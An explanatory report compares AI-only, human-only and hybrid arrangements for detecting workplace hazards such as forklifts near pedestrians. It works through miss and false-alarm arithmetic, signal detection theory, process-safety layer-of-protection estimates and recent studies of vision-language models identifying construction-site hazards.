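# AI-only, human-only and hybrid hazard detection at work: missed warnings, perceived risk and responsibility

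## The three arrangements and what each asks of people

Hazard detection at work means noticing that something could injure someone and warning them in time. For most of industrial history, people did this unaided, with supervisors walking the floor, drivers checking their mirrors and workers shouting warnings. Factories, building sites, mines, railways and process plants now also use artificial intelligence (AI), usually software that interprets camera images or sensor readings. An employer can leave detection to the software (AI-only), leave it to people (human-only) or use both (hybrid). The choice affects which dangers go unnoticed, how risky the work feels and who is held responsible when no warning is given.

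### A factory with forklifts

Suppose forklifts and people on foot share the aisles of a factory. No other equipment kills and injures as many people at work as the forklift, according to *Developing a forklift traffic management plan*, guidance from the Australian state regulator WorkSafe Victoria, and most of the fatal accidents have involved someone on foot. The factory has cameras above the aisles and software that picks out people and forklifts in the images.

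A hazard is a condition that can injure someone, such as a person standing in the path of a moving truck. An alert is the detector's signal that a hazard is present. When there is a hazard, the result is a hit if a warning reaches the people at risk and a miss if none does. A miss can happen, for example, because a stack of pallets blocked the camera's view or because a supervisor dismissed the software's alert. A false alarm is an alert when nobody is in danger, such as one set off by a coat on a hook. For most of the day there is neither a hazard nor an alert.

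The hit rate is the share of real hazards that the detector or the whole arrangement catches. If 50 people walk into a truck's path in a month and 45 of them get a warning, the hit rate is 90%. The hit rate doesn't account for false alarms, so software that raised an alert for every passing truck would score 100%. The software's hit rate can also differ from the whole arrangement's, because a correct alert that the supervisor dismisses counts as a hit for the software but a miss for the factory.

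*Event recognition for improved safety management*, a case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a close real counterpart. An Irish company sells software that plugs into a site's existing security cameras and logs events such as encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, speeding trucks and missing high-visibility clothing. The customer's own health and safety staff write the rules for what counts as an event, so the software won't flag a danger that no rule covers, however clear the footage. EU-OSHA lists the difficulty of deciding what to capture among the main barriers to using the system well.

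### Who sees the hazard and who decides

Hybrids come in several forms. In alert review, a human reviewer confirms or dismisses each AI alert before it has any effect. In independent checking, the software warns people directly, and a person looks for hazards without waiting for alerts. An employer can ask the same supervisors to do both. With an automatic stop, the machine brakes first and a person can override it.

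| Arrangement | Who sees the hazard first | Who decides | Time available | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | The software | The software | Nearly all the time before the truck arrives | The warning still sounds, but the driver or pedestrian has to act on it |
| Human-only | Driver, supervisor or colleague | The same person | Whatever remains when that person looks | No warning |
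| Alert review | The software | The reviewer | Whatever remains after the reviewer has decided | No warning, unless the alert goes out by itself after a delay |
| Independent checking | Software or person | Either one alone | Depends on which notices first | The software's warnings still sound; hazards it cannot detect pass unannounced |
| Review and independent checking together | Software or person | The person | As in alert review for the software's alerts | No warning from either |
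| Automatic stop with override | A sensor on the truck | The truck's controls, then the driver | The stop needs no human reaction; the driver can take time over the override | The truck stays where it is |

Alert review can leave little time to act on a warning. A truck moving at 2.5 metres per second (9 kilometres an hour) covers ten metres in four seconds. The image processing, the warning, the driver's reaction and the braking must all fit into those four seconds, and alert review adds a second person's decision. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, call it unfeasible to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. Steering a car demands more than pressing "confirm", but a reviewer who has to look at an image, understand it and decide is still likely to use up most of the four seconds.

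Live alert review therefore suits hazards that build up over minutes, such as a slow gas leak or a tiring driver, much better than sudden ones, such as a person stepping out from behind a rack. With forklifts, people usually review events afterwards. Safety managers who use the Irish system analyse the log of events and change the workplace in response. One British retailer revised its induction and training programme, and an Irish shipping group ran safety campaigns about its cranes. EU-OSHA says the system also gives early warnings, but the customer examples it cites are of this slower kind. Such changes may well protect pedestrians later, but a log entry read the next morning is still a missed warning for the person who was in the aisle.

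Human-only detection can include equipment such as mirrors and closed-circuit television. *RR1084 Forklift truck reverse sensor systems assessment*, an older report from HSE, Britain's safety regulator, notes that both rely on the driver's own observation, whereas ultrasonic, radar and radio-tag sensors can detect an obstacle by themselves. A truck with a reversing camera and a screen in the cab therefore still belongs in the human-only row, because the screen doesn't help a driver who is looking the other way.

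With AI-only detection, someone still has to brake or step back to avoid an accident, and everyone on the floor has to decide how safe to assume they are when the system gives no warning.

The last column of the table is largely a design choice. *Smart digital systems for improving worker safety and health* (Hess, Skoczylas and colleagues, 2024) describes a sensor insole for people who work alone. When the sensor finds the wearer lying flat, the insole vibrates. If the wearer does not react within 30 seconds, it sends the employer an alert with the location. Sending the alert by default makes sense because an unconscious worker cannot press anything. A factory could likewise let alerts through if a reviewer does not respond within a second or two, but this would cause more false alarms on the floor.

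The automatic stop takes this furthest. SOE, the British Society of Operations Engineers, describes industrial trucks at a concrete products firm that brake by themselves when three metres from an object. The driver can then press an override button to proceed at slow speed if the path is safe. A driver who freezes or daydreams loses only some working time. The driver's dangerous mistake is now pressing the button when someone is there. As in any other design, the sensor may also fail to detect a person.

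*Impact of AI-driven Safety Systems on Worker Well-being* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), a Dutch survey experiment, described to its respondents a hybrid that combines review with independent checking. AI monitors the factory floor continuously, while supervisors make their own checks and review the AI's alerts before issuing recommendations. The supervisors can find hazards that the software cannot, but if a supervisor is away from the screen, the software's warnings are blocked too. Independent checking without review avoids this problem, which considerably affects the number of missed hazards.

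### The sensors, and how common AI-only operation is

Industry uses other detectors besides cameras. The nine case studies that Hess and colleagues compared for EU-OSHA include a portable detector that measures up to six gases and alerts the wearer when a reading passes its limit. Customers use it in sewers, mines and water treatment. Fixed leak detectors on pipes and tanks can work from gas concentration, pressure or sound. Wearables include an armband that monitors air quality and noise, devices that track vibration or posture, and a headband that estimates the fatigue of drivers and vehicle operators from the brain's electrical signals. Many of these devices send their data to a supervisor as well as to the wearer, so the same device can fit an AI-only or a hybrid arrangement.

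A gas detector that compares a reading with a fixed limit can hardly be called AI, but it has the same place in the arrangement because it warns the worker with nobody in between. Recognising a person among racks and pallets is harder, and the rules for testing systems that do this are still developing. HSE's *Annual science review 2026* (2026) lists strengthening AI standards for people-detection systems among the regulator's current work.

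Good figures on AI-only operation do not seem to exist. The nearest European evidence is *OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025), a survey of 25,688 workers in the 27 member states for EU-OSHA. Of these workers, 18% said that their organisation uses digital technology to monitor noise, chemicals, dust or gases around them. The share was 27% in manufacturing and 20% in construction. Only 7% reported monitoring of their own heart rate, blood pressure or posture, while 13% used a wearable device for work. These figures cover monitoring with or without AI, and workers may not know about every sensor on site.

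*The Safety Shift* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, surveyed 1,053 US managers and specialists in safety, operations and supporting IT. One in five reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% reported moderate or limited use, 16% reported pilots or exploratory work, and 2% reported none. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software, so it has an interest in high adoption figures. The survey also counts help with reports and compliance paperwork as AI use. Neither survey shows how many systems warn workers without a person checking first.

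The limited evidence suggests that organisations favour hybrids. Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council found that safety leaders expect AI to inform decisions but want to keep human judgment; 51% named over-reliance on AI as a concern. In the related field of software that allocates, monitors and evaluates work, EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, found that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automate decisions. A reasonable guess is that direct automatic warnings are routine for gas and other simple threshold alarms, and that camera systems more often involve a person at some stage.

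### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the forklift factory uses alert review. The software flags a person behind a rack, the reviewer dismisses the alert, and a truck breaks the person's leg. "Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things. Porter and colleagues distinguish them by adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the injury. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By this test, the reviewer's dismissal was a cause, and so was the decision to route a footpath through a truck lane if the accident could not have happened without it. The test gives only a yes or no answer, but it is also possible to ask how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome. A reviewer who approves every alert unread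 contributes very little, while one who often overrules the software contributes a lot, for better or worse.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Checking alerts is the reviewer's task, and providing enough reviewers might be the plant manager's. Porter and colleagues consider such a role fair only if it is clear, suited to its context, feasible in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a reviewer has four seconds per alert and must also answer a telephone, the role is not feasible and probably conflicts with their other duties.

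People are morally responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. They must have helped to cause the outcome, acted voluntarily, and been able to foresee what might follow. Blame also requires that they fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. A reviewer who dismissed the alert unread to finish a private call seems to meet all these conditions, but one who studied the image carefully and could not see the person because the rack hid them probably does not.

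Legal liability is the duty under the law to pay, or to accept punishment, for harm. It can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. For example, if the reviewer was negligent, common-law courts can make the employer pay compensation even if no manager saw the alert.

The software can cause a failure and can have tasks, but on the standard view, which Porter and colleagues share, it can be neither morally responsible nor legally liable. Without a human reviewer, moral responsibility and legal liability rest with the people and companies that designed, installed and ran the system, or possibly with nobody, if none of them had enough control or could have foreseen the failure. Adding a reviewer creates a different problem, because the reviewer is an obvious person to blame. Scholars call the nearest human a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes blame that belongs partly to others,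 and a "liability sink" when that person takes on others' legal liability in the same way.

### Perceived risk and actual risk

A hazard is a source of potential danger, while risk is how likely people are to be exposed to it and how likely and severe the harm would be. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and elsewhere, draws this distinction and notes that the literature often blurs it. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge a job or workplace to be. The forklift cameras could change it as soon as they are installed. Some workers may feel safer because the cameras are always on, and others may feel less safe because the alerts show them how often a truck comes close. Either could happen without any change in the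 accident rate, and because serious injuries are rare on a single site, it may take years to tell whether the rate has changed.

The camera log records more encounters between people and trucks when someone loosens the rule for what counts as an encounter, even if the aisles are no more dangerous, so evidence on injuries has to come from proper evaluations. *The impact of emerging technology on safety at work* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025) concludes that employers still need high-quality evaluations before they can adopt such technology with confidence.

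There are other harms to count besides collisions. Schulte and colleagues gathered 216 sources on how AI itself may endanger workers, of which 99 dealt with stress and fatigue from more intense work, 60 with inappropriate monitoring and management, and 35 with the loss of skills through dependence on AI. These counts show how much authors have written on each subject, not how large the dangers are. Skill loss is directly relevant to hybrids because they rely on a reviewer to respond when the system makes an error, and losing skills may weaken that ability.

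## How combining a detector and a reviewer changes misses and false alarms

Reviewing alerts can reduce false alarms, but it cannot increase the number of hazards found. In the forklift factory, a reviewer can dismiss the software's false alarms but receives no alert if the software overlooks someone behind a rack.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish setups in which a person acts once, at the end of the software's work, from those in which the two interact more extensively. They warn that these setups can fail in ways the person cannot control. A clear example is a hazard the software doesn't flag, which only independent checking can find.

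### A worked example

Suppose the factory divides its working time into 10,000 short observation periods, and someone is in a truck's path in 100 of them. The software raises an alert in 90% of the periods with a hazard (its hit rate) and 2% of the periods without one (its false-alarm rate). All the rates in this example are invented.

The software finds 90 hazards and misses 10. It also raises false alarms in 198 (2%) of the 9,900 periods without a hazard, so only 31% of its 288 alerts are true. The false alarms outnumber the hits because safe periods are 99 times as common as dangerous ones. In a factory with 10 hazards instead of 100, the same software would produce 9 hits and about 200 false alarms, so only 4% of alerts would be true.

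If a reviewer then confirms 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones, 81 hits and about 40 false alarms remain. Two-thirds of the warnings that reach the drivers are now true, but misses have risen from 10 to 19.

The reviewer removed 158 false alarms but added nine misses, or about 18 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. This trade is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm is just a beep in a forklift cab, the trade is almost certainly not worthwhile, unless the beeps are so frequent that drivers stop responding to them. Review is much easier to justify if each false alarm empties a chemical plant for an afternoon.

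Suppose instead that the software warns people directly, while a supervisor patrols the floor and finds 60% of the hazards the software catches and 60% of those it misses. The patrol finds six of the software's ten misses, so the factory finds 96 hazards in total. All 198 false alarms remain, not counting any that the patrol adds. Even a fairly poor second detector can be useful, since the patrol adds these six hazards although it would find only 60 by itself.

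If the patrol finds only 30% of hazards, perhaps because the supervisor has come to rely on the software, the combined total falls to 93. It falls to 92 if the patrol finds only 20% of the 10 hazards the software misses. This can happen even when the patrol still finds 60 hazards overall, if 58 of them are among the 90 the software has already caught.

The factory could also use both review and a patrol. Review leaves 19 hazards without a warning, and a patrol that finds 60% of these brings the total found to about 92, with 40 false alarms. That is more hazards found and fewer false alarms than with the software alone. However, the patrol has to find at least 47% of the 19 to make up for the nine that the reviewer dismissed. If it finds 30%, the total is only 87. The total is also 87 if the same supervisor does both jobs, never checks an aisle after dismissing an alert there, and finds 60%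 of the remaining hazards elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Hazards found | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 10 | 198 |
| Alert review | 81 | 19 | 40 |
| Software and a patrol that finds 60% | 96 | 4 | 198 |
| Software and a patrol that finds 30% | 93 | 7 | 198 |
| Software and a patrol that finds 20% of the software's misses | 92 | 8 | 198 |
| Review and a patrol that finds 60% | 92 | 8 | 40 |
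| Review and a patrol that finds 30% | 87 | 13 | 40 |

Let *h* be the software's hit rate, *r* the share of true alerts that the reviewer confirms, and *p* the share of hazards that an independent patrol finds. Alert review finds a share *hr* of the hazards, which cannot exceed *h*. Software with a patrol finds 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*), which cannot be lower than *h*. Review and patrol together find 1 − (1 − *hr*)(1 − *p*), which can be higher or lower than *h*.

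### Sensitivity and threshold

Camera software typically gives each image a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. The factory could therefore have cut its false alarms by raising the threshold instead of using a reviewer, and a fair assessment of the reviewer has to take that option into account.

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separates a detector's ability to tell hazards from harmless scenes (its sensitivity) from its readiness to raise an alert (its threshold). Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the usual measure of sensitivity:

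*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector that guesses has a *d′* of zero. The software's *d′* is 1.28 − (−2.05), or about 3.3. The reviewer's figures, 90% and 20%, give a *d′* of about 2.1.

If the software's scores follow normal curves, raising its threshold until only 40 false alarms remain would leave about 75 hits. Using the reviewer instead leaves 81 hits with the same number of false alarms. The reviewer therefore adds information that helps the factory find about six more hazards than raising the threshold would, although the factory still finds fewer than it did with the original threshold and no reviewer.

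Lowering the software's threshold and having the reviewer check the extra alerts would gain the factory almost nothing. If the software's hit rate rose to 97% at the same sensitivity, it would raise about 720 false alarms. The reviewer would have to check 819 alerts instead of 288, and 87 hits and 144 false alarms would remain after review. The software could achieve roughly the same result without a reviewer at a suitable threshold. Because this reviewer confirms only 90% of the software's hits, the total would stay below 90 hits at any threshold.

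In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) used a mathematical model of operators who respond to a detector's alerts, in settings such as automated factories and power-plant control rooms. They showed that the threshold that works best for the detector alone isn't the best one for the detector and the person together, because their combined performance depends heavily on how the person monitors and how much other work they have. Designers usually choose the threshold that is best for the detector alone, so a supplier's recommended threshold may be wrong for a factory that adds a reviewer.

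The reviewer also has a threshold. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should dismiss an alert only when the chance that someone is in danger is below about 1%. The reviewer in the example dismisses alerts much too readily. They dismiss 9 true alerts and 158 false ones, so a dismissed alert has about a 5% chance of being real.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the same theory to study how well people detect AI errors in general. The theory helps in choosing a remedy. A sharper image could improve the reviewer's sensitivity, while an instruction to confirm when in doubt would only move the threshold.

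Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the most that a person and an alerting device can achieve together. In their model, the person examines every case, with or without an alert, and makes the final decision. This is more than alert review, since the person can also give a warning when the device is silent. The best combined sensitivity is approximately

*d′* (combined) = √(*d′*ₕ² + *d′*ₐ² − 0.3 *d′*ₕ *d′*ₐ)

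where *h* stands for the human and *a* for the device. If both have a sensitivity of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the device has 2 and the person 1, they can reach only about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. And these are upper limits. When one party is much better than the other, a person who gives the alerts too much or too little weight can easily make the combination worse than the better party alone. For a highly sensitive detector, the danger is a person who trusts it too little.

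### Correlated errors

Meyer and Kuchar's formula assumes that the person and the device make errors independently. In the factory, a stack of pallets that blocks the camera's view affects both the software and a reviewer who looks at the same image. A patrol in the aisle may see behind the pallets, but poor light or a dark jacket could cause both the patrol and the camera to miss someone.

*Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants monitored a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm used the same information, partly different information or entirely separate information. Their combined sensitivity fell as the overlap grew, and the benefits of the alarm did not always outweigh its drawbacks. The alarm did worst when the overlap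 was large, a condition the experimenter thought more typical of real life.

The same problem arises when one worker checks another's work. After an overflowing petrol tank led to the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group warned that such checks often reduce risk less than people expect (*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, 2009). If the first worker points out the wrong valve, the checker may correctly confirm that it is closed without noticing the mistake. The group suggests asking why the checker would spot an error that the first worker missed. If there is no good answer, the site should claim no reduction in risk from the check.

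Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, are stricter still. They normally don't count a worker or supervisor as protection against an initial mistake by someone else in the same workgroup, because colleagues quickly come to trust one another.

The factory's patrol should have a different view from the cameras. A supervisor who concentrates on the corners that the cameras cover badly might find fewer hazards overall but more of those that the software misses. If the patrol found 80% of the software's misses, the factory would find 98 hazards, even if the patrol noticed none of the 90 that the software found.

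### The cost of delay

The calculations so far count every confirmed alert as a warning in time. If a quarter of the 81 confirmed warnings arrive after the truck does, only about 61 count as hits, roughly as many as the patrol finds without any software. A patrol can also be too late, because a person may step into a truck's path and out again before the supervisor reaches the aisle, and the patrol's 60% figure has to allow for this.

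When a hazard develops slowly, a designer can make up for the delay by raising the alert earlier. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a fuel tank that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic shutdown takes two minutes to stop the flow, so another 40 cubic metres enter the tank and the level rises 8 centimetres. An operator takes five minutes, so 100 cubic metres enter and the level rises 20 centimetres. The operator's alarm therefore has to sound 20 centimetres below the shutdown level, and the site loses a little storage space. Another site in the group's examples had no automatic shutdown and allowed ten minutes for a response, based on timed emergency exercises.

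The forklift factory could likewise raise alerts when the truck is further away. This would allow more time, but more of the alerts would be false alarms about people who were going to step aside anyway.

### How process engineers count operators and automatic trips

Process plants have combined alarms, operators and automatic shutdowns for decades, and their engineers have conventions for estimating how often each fails. In their vocabulary, an alarm alerts an operator, while a trip automatically brings the process to a safe state, for example by closing a valve.

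The main international standard for trips in this industry is IEC 61511. Its publisher, IEC (2026), still lists the 2016 edition of the main requirements, with a 2017 amendment, as current. The standard grades trips by safety integrity level (SIL), based on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a trip fails when the plant needs it. That probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 for SIL 1, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for SIL 2.

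In layer of protection analysis, an engineer estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Frederickson's *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (2002) reproduces an example from a draft annex to the standard, in which a reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years. One of the protections is a low-flow alarm, after which an operator shuts off the steam. The analysts give this protection a failure probability of 0.1. They estimate that a fire would occur once in ten million years with all the protections, and once in a million years without counting the operator's response.

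Several sources support 0.1 as the usual failure probability for an operator. HSE gives 0.1 as typical and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care in alarm design, instructions and training might achieve. Bridges and Clark expect about 0.05 under ideal conditions and would normally round it up to 0.1. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows no figure below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm, counting the sensor, the operator and the valve together. A site that wants to claim a lower figure has to assess the whole arrangement formally under the standard, and even then the group rules out SIL 2 for any function that relies on an operator's response.

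*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) accepts a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, can see whether the action is working, and does not depend on several people in an emergency. Bridges, Dowell and Massello are safety consultants who favour greater use of operators, so these conditions are unlikely to be too strict. A forklift reviewer with four seconds falls far short of the 15 minutes. For people under stress, the draft annex in Frederickson gives a failure probability of 0.5 to 1.

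For example, a tank's level control might fail once in ten years, and each failure would cause an overflow unless something else intervened. This example assumes that an operator fails with probability 0.1 and a SIL 2 trip with probability 0.01, the weaker end of the SIL 2 range.

| Protection | Overflows per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Operator responding to an alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100 years |
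| Automatic trip | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Trip that acts only after an operator confirms | 0.1 × 0.109 = 0.0109 | 92 years |
| Automatic trip and a separate operator alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The last two rows use the same operator and the same trip. When the operator has to confirm, both must work, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the protection fails with probability 0.109. When either can stop the flow alone, the tank overflows only if both fail, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The first arrangement is more than 100 times as likely to fail, only because the operator can block the trip.

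The figure of 10,000 years holds only if the alarm and the trip fail independently. If they share a level sensor that fails 1 time in 200, and their overall failure probabilities stay at 0.1 and 0.01, a sensor failure disables both. The estimate then becomes about once in 1,800 years.

In practice, analysts often handle such links badly. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to HSE. They found that the studies treated dependencies inconsistently and that most used some inappropriate or highly uncertain data. Human factors also strongly influenced the results. The estimates in the table are therefore rough orders of magnitude at best, though the gap between the last two rows is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

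### When an automatic stop creates a hazard

As Bridges and colleagues point out, the argument for keeping an operator in control is that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. Some shutdowns are themselves dangerous. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a vessel that separates liquid from vapour, where a false low-level trip closes a valve, so liquid builds up and can flow into the vapour line. HSE notes that some processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling, to stay safe, so cutting the power would be the wrong response. A forklift that brakes hard with a raised load could drop it or tip over.

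Designers who follow IEC 61511 set a maximum rate for false trips. They also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare at once.

Restarting is risky too. According to Bridges and Clark, workers who are tired after long extra hours before a restart can make errors 10 to 20 times as often as usual. Suppose the tank's trip operates falsely once in five years, and each restart has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident as bad as an overflow. This adds 0.0002 accidents a year to the 0.001 overflows that remain with the trip. If fatigue makes restarts 20 times as dangerous, they add 0.004 accidents a year and cause more harm than the remaining overflows. The total of 0.005 is still half the 0.01 expected with an operator alone. The operator alone would be safer only if more than about 1 false trip in 22 led to such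 an accident.

Engineers can also reduce false trips without a human reviewer by requiring two sensors to agree before a shutdown. Bridges and colleagues show this arrangement on a set of storage spheres. It has the same weakness as alert review, since either sensor can block a necessary shutdown by failing. But the second sensor responds almost instantly, and engineers can test it regularly to keep its failure probability far below an operator's 0.1.

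## How well AI, people and the two together find industrial hazards

The forklift example used invented rates. Most measured rates come from construction, where researchers have people or software identify hazards in photographs of building sites, then compare the answers with a list from safety experts. These tests define hazards broadly, so both welding fumes and a moving excavator count.

### People alone

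In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (2020), Uddin, Albert and colleagues tested 287 workers from 57 US workplaces, who had 13 years' experience on average. A panel of 17 safety professionals had listed 120 hazards in 16 photographs of real sites. Each worker looked at two photographs and reported every hazard they could find. The researchers left out categories with very few examples, leaving 115 hazards.

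The workers found 60% of the gravity hazards, such as falls and loose objects at height. They found 42% to 45% of the motion, electrical and temperature hazards, but only 15% of the pressure hazards, 9% of the chemical hazards and 5% of the radiation hazards. Weighting each category by its number of hazards gives an overall hit rate of about 43%.

This average is a poor guide to any particular danger. In one photograph, 27 of 34 workers (79%) reported nearby mobile equipment, the hazard in the test most like a forklift in an aisle. At the other extreme is radiation, which includes ultraviolet light from welding. A welder who always wears a mask may not think to mention it, so some of these omissions are probably less dangerous than they look.

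Carter and Smith's *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006) examined method statements, the documents in which contractors set out in advance how they will do a job. On three British projects, the highest levels of hazard identification were 89.9%, 72.8% and 66.5%. Writers on construction safety often say that up to half of hazards are overlooked, and *Investigating situation awareness transition in construction hazard recognition*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, cites the 2006 paper for that figure. But Carter and Smith's study did not measure what workers notice on site, and its figures do not imply that half the hazards were missing.

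Other figures have equally mixed origins. Uddin and colleagues quote miss rates of up to 33% for the United Kingdom, over 40% for the United States and up to 57% for Australia, though the Australian figure appears to come from an underground mine. "About half" is a fair summary of how well people find hazards in photographs, but it isn't a rate measured among people at work.

There is less evidence on safety staff. They write the answer key for the photograph tests, so those tests cannot show what they overlook. They also disagree with each other. In *Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models* (La Fata, Barone and Cammarata, 2026), three fire service professionals and a labour inspector, each with 30 years' experience, rated the danger in 102 photographs. For one photograph, two of them rated the danger low, one medium and one high.

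### AI alone

Recent tests mostly cover vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. Older camera software locates people and machines and applies a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance. A vision-language model can in principle answer much more open questions, such as "What is dangerous in this picture?"

Without extra help, these models have done badly. In *How Reliable Are Large Language Models?*, a 2025 conference paper, Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues tested five general models on what appear to be the same 16 photographs and 120 hazards. The test was zero-shot, so the models received no examples or special training. Their average hit rate, the share of the hazards they found, was 30%. Their average precision, the share of the hazards they reported that were on the experts' list, was only 31%. Anthropic's Claude had the best precision, at 42%,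 and Google's Gemini 2.0 had the best hit rate, at 33%. Like the workers, the models did worst on less obvious hazards such as noise, radiation and pressure. Some of their "false" reports may have been real hazards that the experts didn't list, but this can't explain the low hit rate.

Models do much better when combined with other software. *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. For each new photograph, the software finds the five most similar photographs in a library of 1,040 labelled photographs. The model then examines the new photograph with the labels of those five as context. It may report a hazard only if it finds visible evidence of unsafe behaviour, of an unsafe physical condition and of a failure in safeguards or supervision.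 For each confirmed hazard, the software looks up the relevant regulations and writes a report.

The test used 260 other photographs with 421 hazards in ten categories. Two annotators with three and four years' experience in construction safety labelled the photographs, and agreed closely on a sample they both labelled. When simply asked to list hazards, GPT-4V had a hit rate of 0.658 and a precision of 0.451. The full pipeline raised these to 0.896 and 0.939. The number of hazards found rose from about 277 to 377, and false reports fell from about 337 to 24. Most of the improvement came from the similar photographs, which on their own gave a hit rate of 0.898 and a precision of 0.950.

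The choice of model mattered less than the pipeline. Orooje and colleagues compared models by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if both the hit rate and precision are high. Replacing GPT-4V with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro raised F1 from 0.535 to 0.621 without the pipeline and from 0.917 to 0.928 with it.

The figures would probably be lower elsewhere. The test photographs came from the same three collections as the library, although the researchers made sure that no scene appeared in both. The annotators also used the same categories and visible signs as the pipeline, so the test posed the problem in the form the software was designed to solve.

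It also seems odd that the hit rate rose from 0.658 to 0.706 in a simpler variant, where a second check could only delete claims from GPT-4V's first answer. Deleting claims can't uncover hazards, so perhaps the variant started from a fresh answer. Either way, small differences between the variants deserve little weight.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated why models raise so many false alarms. The test used 355 pairs of images of a worker and an excavator. Each pair kept the scene, the machine and the worker's appearance the same, but placed the worker close to the excavator in one image and well away from it in the other. Of two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 74% of the distant scenes as hazardous and InternVL3.5-8B flagged all of them.

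The models did register the distance, since Zhou could tell from their internal activity, with fair to good accuracy, whether the worker was near or far. They also gave the near scene a higher hazard score in 79% of the pairs for one model and 73% for the other. However, the presence of a worker affected the score 2.4 times as much as distance in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's rate of hazard reports fell to 11%. In the forklift factory, a model like this would raise an alert nearly every time a person and a truck appeared in the same image.

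Zhou then made Qwen's decision depend on the model's internal signal of distance. Qwen correctly cleared 58% of safe scenes, up from 36%, without detecting fewer hazards. This was a larger gain than changing the threshold achieved, but the false-alarm rate of 42% would still be far too high for a live warning system.

Another approach is to use conventional software to find the people and machines first. Adil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification*, tested this with six vision-language models small enough to run on modest hardware at a site. The best model's F1 rose from 0.345 to 0.506, and the extra step added only 2.5 milliseconds per image. For a hazard that depends mainly on distance, a detector with a fixed distance rule may still work better.

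The models in all these tests were about one to three years old by late 2026, so the results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

### From photographs to a live site

Precision looks much better in tests than it would be in use, because test photographs usually show something dangerous, while a camera on a site mostly records safe scenes. La Fata and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the danger in their 102 photographs and compared its ratings with the experts' average. GPT-4o had a hit rate of 70% and a precision of 94%. But the experts considered 92 of the photographs hazardous, so calling every photograph hazardous would have given a precision of 90%.

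GPT-4o raised false alarms on four of the ten safe photographs. Ten photographs are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if it were near 40% and someone were in danger in 1% of observation periods, as in the forklift example, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be true.

Even the best pipeline could produce many false alarms. It made 24 false reports in 260 photographs, or about one for every 11 photographs. At that rate, a camera that took a picture every four seconds, or 900 an hour, would lead to about 80 false reports an hour. Many would repeat the same mistake about the same scene, so there would be fewer separate alarms, but a supervisor could hardly review them all carefully.

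The pipeline is also slow, taking 3.6 seconds per image on average and more than six seconds for the slowest 5%. In 3.6 seconds, the forklift in the earlier example travels nine metres. Orooje and colleagues recommend the pipeline for periodic inspections and single images rather than continuous video.

Image quality also affected how many hazards the pipeline found. It found 94% in photographs without obvious defects, but 85% in poor light, 81% when something partly hid the hazard and 77% when the image was blurred. Dust, rain and moving machinery could make such images more common on a working site than in a collection of photographs.

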